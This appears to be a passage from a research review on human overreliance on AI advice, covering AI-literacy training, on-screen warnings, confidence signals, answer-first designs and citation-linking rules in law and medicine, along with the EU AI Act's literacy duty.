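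Earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru summarise had better results. In one, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data, which significantly reduced people's reliance on its wrong answers. Morrill and Noetel gave people a five-minute text on AI, and the readers then made fewer mistakes of both kinds. In a study by Bo and colleagues, reminders to verify the output also reduced both kinds of mistake.

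TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse during the session. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped where a general call for distrust didn't because it told people when to doubt the system. A lawyer who knows that language models often apply repealed statutes can look up the current version, but one who knows only that "AI makes mistakes" has to check everything or guess what to check. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since Morrill and Noetel's text was meant to raise general AI literacy. A better test would compare both kinds of warning on the same task.

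Longer teaching may do more. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop later judged AI answers to science problems more accurately than 40 who did not. This is the most encouraging comparison with an untrained group, but class timetables decided who attended, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. The pupils were also tested two days after the workshop, whereas a hospital would want to know whether staff still checked AI answers six months later.

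### Training law students

Teaching people to use AI well can make them use it more. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. They randomly assigned the students to work without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with the same access after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade. Students with access but no training did not get better grades than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

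This is good evidence that a short lesson can help law students get more from AI. But the study measured grades, so it doesn't show that students became better at catching the AI's errors. Chen and Bao estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that the benefit came mainly from more students using the model rather than from better use by those who would have used it anyway. If training leads more lawyers to use a chatbot without changing how they check its output, more false citations could reach the courts even as the average brief improves.

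Two other trials with law students compared working with AI to working without it, so they don't show whether law schools should teach AI literacy. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. All 60 students had first learned how to use it, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. A later trial at the University of Minnesota, with about 100 students and newer tools, found much larger gains, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

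LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* reports on an Australian study in which 28 of the 72 law students on a course let researchers examine their assignments. Several had not followed the guidelines and training they had received on responsible AI use. Completely invented sources were rare, but irrelevant, inaccurate or fabricated information was more common. The students who volunteered their work may have been more careful than the 44 who did not.

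### Learning from AI's failures

People may learn more from encountering an AI failure than from a lecture about one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students, 71.1% of whom had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The paper concludes that students often start checking only after a bad experience, and recommends teaching them to actively look for faults in AI output.

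The survey doesn't show that bad experiences cause more checking. Students usually discover a fake citation by looking it up, so those who check more will find more fakes, even if finding them doesn't change their habits. The students also rated their own checking and may have overstated it.

A law school could test fairly cheaply whether practice with AI errors works better than a lecture about them. It could randomly choose half of a class to work through an AI-written brief with planted errors, such as an invented case, a false quotation and a repealed statute, while the other half hears a lecture about the same errors. Some weeks later, both halves would write an ordinary assignment with AI help, without knowing that anyone would count the false citations. The delay matters because people who have just been fooled by a fake case may check carefully for a day or two and then stop.

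Medical schools could adapt the exercise by Hayden and colleagues, who recommend combining teaching on AI's limits with practice cases, followed by a teacher-led discussion. In the discussion, each student could learn whether the chatbot had improved their answer, which the students didn't know when they rated the AI's influence. Doctors rarely get such feedback in practice, where a missed diagnosis may come to light months later in another clinic.

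### Courses that courts order

Some judges now order lawyers to take training after an AI error. Judge Edwards in Louisiana, for example, ordered the lawyer who had filed seven false quotations to take a three-hour course. That is less than a sixth as long as the training the doctors in Pakistan had, although checking a quotation is much simpler than diagnosing a patient.

Counting how many lawyers are caught again would be a poor way to evaluate these courses, because repeat cases are too rare. Suppose 5% of sanctioned lawyers are caught again, and a course halves that to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 900 lawyers who took the course and 900 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about three times the number of US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. Judges also choose which lawyers to send. If they mainly send those who apologise and cooperate,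 those lawyers might do better afterwards even if the course taught them nothing.

A researcher could get an answer sooner by checking the citations in ten briefs that each lawyer filed in the year after the sanction. Courts could also require more from the course than a certificate of attendance, which shows only that the lawyer was present for three hours. They could have the lawyer correct the rejected brief and attach the page of each judgment that contains the quoted words, so that the lawyer at least practises the missing skill.

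### Knowing that AI makes mistakes and checking for them

Ignorance explains some false citations, including many in Pfefferkorn's cases, and a short lesson might have prevented them. It would have been less useful to the Illinois firm sanctioned in December 2025, whose lawyers had written about AI's dangers. In the Indian survey, 81.6% of students knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, so most of them would have learned nothing new from a warning about sanctions.

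The detection rate depends on both knowledge and habit. Let *c* be the probability that a reviewer actually makes a check, and *f* the probability that the check exposes an error if there is one. An error then gets caught with probability

*d* = *c* × *f*.

If a busy lawyer checks 30% of citations and her checks expose 60% of the false ones among them, she catches 18% of all false citations. Training that raises the share her checks expose from 60% to 90% would bring this to 27%. If she instead checked 60% of citations without the training, she would catch 36%.

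Invented cases get through mostly because nobody checks them, since they are easy to expose once someone does. AI literacy can help by giving a lawyer a reason to check, but it won't make her much better at it. Catching misdescribed cases and wrong diagnoses depends more on the checker's ability to recognize the error, which often requires legal or medical knowledge. A doctor who knows a great deal about language models but little about rare infections may rightly question a recommendation and still be unable to correct it.

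The increase in *c* from teaching can also be temporary. In *Why Students Struggle To Use AI Responsibly*, Gaskell describes "verification drift", in which students check AI output at first because they know it can be wrong, then check less as they get used to its polished and confident tone. They may still answer correctly when asked whether AI is reliable, so a written test at the end of a course would miss the problem.

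Experiments probably overstate how often trained people check AI output. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than 12 minutes for each case and no patients waiting, while a doctor with a full clinic has more reason to skip the check. This is one reason to test measures other than courses. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested behavioural nudges.

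### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU AI Act makes organisations that develop AI systems or use them professionally responsible for their staff's AI literacy. This duty applies whatever the organisation's size or sector, and whether or not the system is high-risk. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, confirms that the duty covers general-purpose chatbots. Article 4 therefore applies to a hospital that uses an ambient scribe, even if the scribe falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, and to a law firm whose staff research cases with ChatGPT.

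The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally required these organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The Digital Omnibus replaced that wording in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee a particular level in any individual. Organisations must still take account of people's knowledge and experience and of where those people will use the system.

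White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* correctly describes the duty in the new Article 4 as softer, but its summary keeps the phrase "a sufficient level", which the new article doesn't contain. An employer now has to make an effort, but the article sets no standard of knowledge that the effort must reach.

EU legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They also required the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and both the Commission and the member states to support employers' efforts. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, must recommend common objectives.

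The change weakens the duty less than it seems to, because there was no agreed way to measure a sufficient level of AI literacy. A hospital could not have shown that its doctors were literate enough to resist wrong advice, since the doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to it after 20 hours of training. But the old wording gave a regulator grounds to ask about results. A hospital can now meet the duty with a course that doesn't improve its doctors' checking, provided the course is a genuine attempt to develop their knowledge.

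Employers still have legal reasons to take the duty seriously. The law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, written before the amendment took effect, warned of action by national regulators and lawsuits by people harmed. The Bundesnetzagentur still says that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The law doesn't require certificates or a standard course, but the agency recommends recording each course's content, length and participants, and suggests regularly evaluating whether the training has met its objectives. The doctors in Pakistan would have had excellent attendance records, so a hospital can't judge its course by attendance alone. It would have to measure how many AI errors its staff catch afterwards.

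## Can digital literacy protect patients and people without a lawyer?

Members of the public have fewer ways than professionals to catch a chatbot's errors. A doctor who reads a wrong recommendation can compare it with her training and the patient's record, and a pharmacist or colleague may also review it. A patient who asks a chatbot whether his chest pain can wait until Monday usually has neither the knowledge to judge the answer nor anyone else to review it, and he has no duty to check it. People who represent themselves in court do have a duty to check, because Rule 11 covers them too, but they have no legal training and often no subscription to the databases that lawyers use.

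*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In law, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 45% of people thought they would be likely to ask a language model for legal advice. The share was 58% for tenancy problems and 25% for civil disputes.

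### Medical decisions with a chatbot's help

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, using ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify a relevant condition and choose what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, gives the results.

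| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models alone could nearly always name a relevant condition, so participants failed to benefit from most of that knowledge. This is probably because a model tested alone receives the whole written case, while a participant has to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe. More skilled users could avoid some of this loss. Their skill would help much less with choosing a course of action, because the models alone got it wrong 44% of the time.

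The trial used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. More recent studies have tested newer systems, but without lay users. *CARE-Bench* cites one by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

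*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to the test format. On one asthma case, three models were right 0% to 24% of the time when they had to pick from fixed options, but 100% of the time when they could answer freely. Across 17 scenarios, five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages written as a patient would write them than on a rigid test format. The true rate of bad advice may therefore be lower than Ramaswamy's figures suggest. But Bean's trial shows that patients can still make poor decisions with a model that scores well on its own. In one reply that *CARE-Bench* examines, the chatbot needed more information before it could advise a dizzy user, but asked for it only at the end, where the user could easily miss the question.

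### How people judge advice from AI and from professionals

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered for the public on the website HealthTap. Four physicians graded the AI answers, putting 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In one of three experiments, 96 people rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

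| | Rated valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People were about as willing to follow a poor AI answer as a good one, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, which is about what chance would produce.

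The paper's title overstates the case a little. The physicians who sorted the answers knew that AI had written them. Six other physicians graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Lay people who considered the two about equally valid were therefore close to expert opinion. The 87% figure is more worrying, although the low-accuracy group included answers that physicians had mostly marked "maybe" rather than wrong. The participants also only imagined being the patient, and the study used GPT-3, which is several generations old.

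Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. They had ChatGPT-4o and practising lawyers answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. When they didn't know the source, they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with new participants produced a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82.

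When another group saw a label on each answer, the gap almost disappeared (7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers). The label seems to have raised the lawyers' ratings more than it lowered ChatGPT's. In the third experiment, people without labels could also tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so they may have preferred ChatGPT's answers even when they suspected that ChatGPT wrote them. The ratings reflect what people said they would do. A confident answer may also deserve its rating if it is right.

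One question, about a ticket issued under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law", shows why a lay reader might not notice an error. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, but ChatGPT repeated the name in the question and described the offence as obstructing the road. Even someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes has no particular reason to doubt that answer.

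### Warnings on the screen

A warning is an inexpensive form of public education, and it sometimes works. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans a mixture of true and false answers written by GPT-3.5. Half of the participants also saw a notice that the responses might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered their accuracy ratings for false answers without significantly lowering those for true ones. The effect was small and mostly limited to opinion. Participants who saw the notice clicked "dislike" more often than those who didn't, but clicked "like" and "share" about as often. The researchers also asked participants to rate each answer's accuracy, which a person looking for a remedy or a filing deadline may not do.

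Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured whether people changed their decisions. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, among people whose first answer differed from the advice, a reminder to verify it raised the share who followed good advice from 66% to 71% and the share who resisted bad advice from 44% to 56%. On the bean estimates, the reminder did not significantly improve the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same notice every day may learn to ignore it.

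The researchers also highlighted the words that the model was least sure of. On the logic questions, this raised the share of people who resisted bad advice from 44% to 62%, but the share who followed good advice fell from 66% to 52%. That fall was not statistically significant. A similar fall on the bean estimates was significant when the researchers counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely.

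Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Let *a* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, *G* the rise in the share of bad advice that people resist, and *L* the fall in the share of good advice that they follow. The share of correct decisions about whether to follow the advice changes by

(1 − *a*)*G* − *aL*.

With *G* at 18 points and *L* at 14, the highlighting gives a net gain of 2 points if the model is right half the time, but a net loss of almost 11 points if it is right 90% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the highlighting is worthwhile only if following bad advice does at least seven times as much harm as ignoring good advice. That may be true for chest pain, where the bad advice is to stay at home, but it is unlikely for a mild rash.

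Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a lesson about AI's unreliability lowered people's general trust in it, but the false statements they then read influenced their reasoning about as much as before. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Anyone writing such a description for patients would need to know where the chatbot fails, and the researchers studying ChatGPT Health disagree about that.

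### Lessons for the public

Lessons can also change how people feel about AI more than how they use it. Puppart and Aru report that in the Estonian experiment, pupils who read the longer text about ChatGPT felt better informed about how it works and how to use it wisely, but their decisions were no better.

The French school workshop changed pupils' behaviour. Each pupil received suggested prompts for six science problems, three of which left out information the chatbot needed. According to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Bean's participants might have benefited from the same skill, because a patient who leaves out a symptom gets advice that doesn't take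 it into account. But the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is what a litigant most needs to do.

The pupils' questionnaire answers about AI did not reliably predict how they behaved, which is a reason for caution about similar surveys. In the one reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust after encountering hallucinations and 49% reported no change. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. That is sensible, but we can't tell from the survey whether they would stick to it if they had to wait three weeks for an appointment.

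It is also unclear who most needs the lessons. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people with less AI literacy were more receptive to AI, partly because it seemed magical to them. In the study that Neuroscience News reported, people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance most. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns willingness to use AI and the second concerns how well people think they have done with it. A library course might teach someone that a chatbot isn't magic but leave them too confident that they can spot its mistakes. The experiments described here tested pupils, students and paid online volunteers, so they are a poor guide to how such a course would affect a retired person with a new prescription.

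### Help for people without a lawyer

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. The study found no evidence that these plaintiffs won more often, and courts were more likely to dismiss complaints whose style suggested AI drafting.

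These figures don't show that AI made the complaints worse. People with weak claims, whom lawyers have turned away, may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. If the success rate stayed the same while more people filed, more people won. But a plaintiff whose complaint only looks professional may spend months on a case that a lawyer would have told them to drop.

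Most people can now do the simplest legal check, which is confirming that a case exists. Free databases such as CourtListener and Google Scholar in the United States, and BAILII in Britain, let anyone search for a judgment and read it. They are less helpful for checking whether the judgment supports the argument or is still good law, because both checks require some legal knowledge.

A clinic can provide some of that knowledge. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a 2025 case in Colorado, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed fabricated citations. According to the *AI Sanction Cases Archive*, an online collection of case summaries, the magistrate judge recommended striking some of their filings and requiring a detailed certification with future ones. The magistrate judge also referred them to the Federal Pro Se Clinic for help with legal research, and the district judge adopted the recommendation.

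The National Law Review recommended that the Tenth Circuit's rule include plain-language examples and give people without lawyers a chance to correct minor mistakes. A useful example could briefly show how to look up a case by name in a free database, leave it out if it can't be found, and search the judgment for any quoted words. People can follow these steps without understanding how a language model works.

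### Should they have the same duties as lawyers?

One reason to hold self-represented litigants to the same duties as lawyers is that an opponent spends just as long looking for an invented judgment whoever cited it, and that opponent may be a tenant or a former spouse paying a lawyer by the hour. Self-represented litigants also account for about 60% of the US entries in Charlotin's database, so a rule that exempted them would miss most of the known US cases. Some of them are also well able to look things up. In a 2025 appeal, for example, doctors from the Department of Veterans Affairs representing themselves cited several nonexistent cases, and the court struck their reply briefs.

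The argument against applying the same rule to laymen is that it is harder on them. A lawyer who can't find a case can usually find another, while someone relying on a chatbot may have no other source of legal argument. A layman who is penalized can also lose a hearing on the merits. In *Smith v. Smith*, a civil rights case in New York, the plaintiff objected to a magistrate judge's recommendations. The district judge found that the objections rested on fictitious case law and therefore did not require a fresh review. The plaintiff might have done better making the same objections in his own words, without citations.

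Judges have often dealt with this by holding people without lawyers to the same duty as lawyers but varying the consequences. In *In re Bryant*, a bankruptcy court said that even people without lawyers must independently verify that the cases they cite exist and support their point. It imposed no sanction because the debtors had withdrawn some of the filings and expressed regret. A Connecticut court was stricter in *Braica v. Frankowski*, where a man suing his probation officer over an alleged sexual assault had cited ten hallucinated cases and ignored every chance to correct his briefs. The court found bad faith and struck the briefs but did not dismiss the case.

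This is a reasonable compromise for invented cases, since looking up a case name requires no legal training. It is harder to defend for the requirement that a case support the argument, especially if the penalty is losing the issue. The wording of the rules leaves judges some room. The Tenth Circuit's proposal, for example, asked for an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", so a judge could expect less from a person with a free database than from a law firm.

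The court in *Bryant* also warned that it might require the debtors to attach printouts of the cases they cited, much as Shay Elbaum has proposed for unpublished cases. For people without a lawyer, this may work better than a signed certificate, because the judge could read each case and decide whether it helps them.

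## Which changes to the review process catch more errors?

Some changes to the review process aim to catch more errors without relying on people to be more careful. For example, a litigant who must attach the cases he cites has to find them first, which can reveal that a case doesn't exist even if he has never heard of AI hallucinations. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments, mostly on written cases or images, but others are still only proposals.

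| Change | Evidence so far | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings on AI advice | Benefit in one randomised trial with planted errors | False reassurance when the rating is wrong |
| Withholding uncertain predictions | Mixed results in one experiment with clinicians | More missed cases |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Several experiments with mixed results | Time and irritation |
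| Links to every cited authority | Proposed; some New York courts can already require them | Time to add the links |
| Software that looks up citations | In use, but its effect on filings is unknown | False alarms |
| Checking opponents' citations | Some judges want it; its effect is unknown | Expense for the other side |
| Software that compares notes with records | Tested against clinicians' judgements, not on the notes they sign | False reassurance about omissions |
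| Planted errors, audits, volume limits and protected time | Mostly proposals for AI review | Reviewers' time |

### A traffic light on AI advice

The trained doctors in Pakistan who followed wrong advice saw no on-screen signal of which recommendations to doubt. The same research group tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial released as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

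One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 percentage points. The registered scoring plan, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces, gives 18 points for the best final diagnosis and 1 for each plausible alternative, so the difference probably depends mostly on whether doctors settled on the right diagnosis.

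According to the trial's registered plan, the software chooses the colour by averaging the confidence scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it is 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 80%, scores of 95, 90 and 40 would average 75 and the light would be red. If the lowest score were 70, the average would be 85 and the light would be orange.

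Averaging works well only if the models make different mistakes. If each model independently endorsed a wrong recommendation 20% of the time, all three would endorse it in 0.8% of cases, compared with 20% if they always made the same mistakes. Real models probably fall in between, since different models often choose the same wrong answer. When they do, the doctor sees an orange or green light next to bad advice, which could be worse than seeing no light.

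The trial may make this problem look smaller than it is. GPT-5.1 helped rate advice that ChatGPT-5.1 had written, but the researchers had added the errors themselves, so the rating models were not judging their own typical mistakes. In practice, a model might recommend an outdated treatment because many of its training texts recommend it, and other models trained on similar texts would be more likely to approve that advice.

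Doctors saw either both cues or neither, so the trial can't show which one helped. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could make doctors more cautious in general but couldn't help them identify the three wrong recommendations, as the light could. A trial with four groups (no cue, each cue alone, and both) would separate the effects. A hospital would want to know this because displaying one accuracy figure costs almost nothing, while the light requires three extra model queries for every recommendation.

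Software can also withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach. Among 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, wrong AI predictions lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, and withholding uncertain predictions eliminated that loss. Among 181 clinicians without that experience, accuracy fell by 12 points, and withholding restored only 3. Their rate of missed cases also stayed 13 points higher than that of clinicians working alone, compared with 2 points for the experienced group. The inexperienced clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance, as the mammogram readers apparently did when the AI flagged nothing.

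Replacing a single recommendation with a list of options doesn't solve the problem either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used six cases, three with good AI advice and three with poor advice. When the AI listed plans to consider, the share of clinicians choosing a listed plan rose from 29.7% to 57.2% for good advice and from 1.8% to 17.8% for poor advice, and the two increases were not significantly different. The FDA used to expect exempt decision-support software to offer a list, but these results suggest that a poor list can also mislead clinicians. Advice about which plans to avoid had much less influence overall.

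### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A review process can have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. It can also make them wait before they see the AI's advice. Psychologists call designs that interrupt quick acceptance cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such designs with 199 US adults recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals.

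| | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | AI advice with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the advice was wrong. They barely changed accuracy across all the meals, which implies that people chose the correct ingredient slightly less often when the advice was right, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing designs reduce reliance on correct advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

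Later work only partly confirms the effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The designs worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. The 2021 experiment had found some benefit for these people, although they improved less than others on the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

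Two more recent studies asked doctors to work in different orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had been given special instructions. Doctors in the AI-first group could read the AI's analysis before giving their own. Those in the clinician-first group answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise those answers. The system also compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

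The AI-first group scored 85% and the clinician-first group 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first). The clinician-first group had improved from 75% after seeing the AI's answer, although some of that gain may have come from a second look at the case. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference.

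These results don't show that working AI-first catches more errors. The researchers had not planted any errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so working AI-first could have raised doctors' scores simply by making them defer to the AI more. Even with advice that good, 12 of the clinician-first group's answers on diagnosis and next steps got worse after the doctors saw the AI's analysis, while 52 improved.

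The clinician-first arrangement had another weakness, because the AI could see the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues had told the model to ignore them, but it still repeated many of them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A hospital could give doctors a more independent second opinion by having the software analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answers, then reveal the result only after the doctor has answered.

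In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order in which people judged skin images with and without AI affected their accuracy. The 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors each answered twice. One group answered without AI and then with it, and the other did the reverse. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either the public or the doctors.

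Whether doctors saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis seemed to affect deference. The study classed doctors as deferential if they got at least some images right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Among doctors who saw explanations written by a language model, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

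The evidence looks weaker than that because the measure is a poor way to count doctors who followed bad advice. Doctors put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of images without AI, and each saw only two or three images with wrong advice. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would have had a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of those images wrong, and so could have appeared to follow its advice. This doesn't explain why the share of doctors who appeared to do so rose when the AI came first.

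The study's finding that wrong AI advice barely affected doctors' accuracy is less reassuring because that accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a "firewall". Expertise probably did help, since medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did.

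The explanations affected the public more. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when they saw only the prediction and a confidence figure, and by 21.1 points when a language model also explained the prediction. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without that explanation and by 13.4 points with it. So an explanation can improve average accuracy and still make people worse at catching errors.

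Answering first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinician-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor who used the procedure for 20 patients a day would need about half an hour more.

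People may also dislike the extra step. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* rated the forcing designs more complex than ordinary AI advice, but not more difficult. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong, so a hospital that relies on satisfaction surveys could choose the less safe design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

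Requiring doctors to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's suits difficult diagnoses better than routine paperwork. A doctor who had to write a full note before opening the ambient scribe's draft would have no use for the scribe. She could instead jot down the main complaint, any change in medication and the plan, then check that all three appear in the draft. This would take less than a minute and might catch some important omissions, but it would need testing.

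### Making legal citations quicker to check

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. It already takes little effort to check whether a legal case exists, and a link can reduce that to a click.

National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes requiring every judgment, statute or other authority in an electronic filing to have a working link to an official source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would discover the problem before filing, and the judge could open each authority without searching for it. Since 2020, New York's Commercial Division, which handles business disputes, has required links to documents in its own electronic files and has allowed judges to require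 links to legal authorities.

According to the proposal, a hallucinated case cannot be linked because it isn't in an authoritative database. That is usually right, but a working link can lead to the wrong case. The volume and page given for *Varghese*, for example, belonged to a real decision, so a program that built links from citation numbers alone could have produced a working link. The lawyer still has to open the page and compare the case name. The rule also wouldn't prevent lawyers from mischaracterising real cases or quoting them selectively, as acknowledged in the article.

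The model rule exempts people without a lawyer unless the court orders otherwise. It also exempts filers who certify that an authority isn't reasonably available electronically, that the court's filing system makes linking impracticable, or that linking would be an undue burden. Exempting people without a lawyer is considerate, but it means the rule doesn't cover most of the known US cases. A court could instead let them link to a free database such as CourtListener, and accept a printout from anyone who doesn't know how to add a link.

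Citation-checking software automates part of this work. It finds each citation in a document, looks up its volume and page in a database, and compares the name, court and year with the entry. It can also search the judgment for quoted words. These matching tasks don't require a language model, but checking whether the case supports the argument usually does and is much harder to automate.

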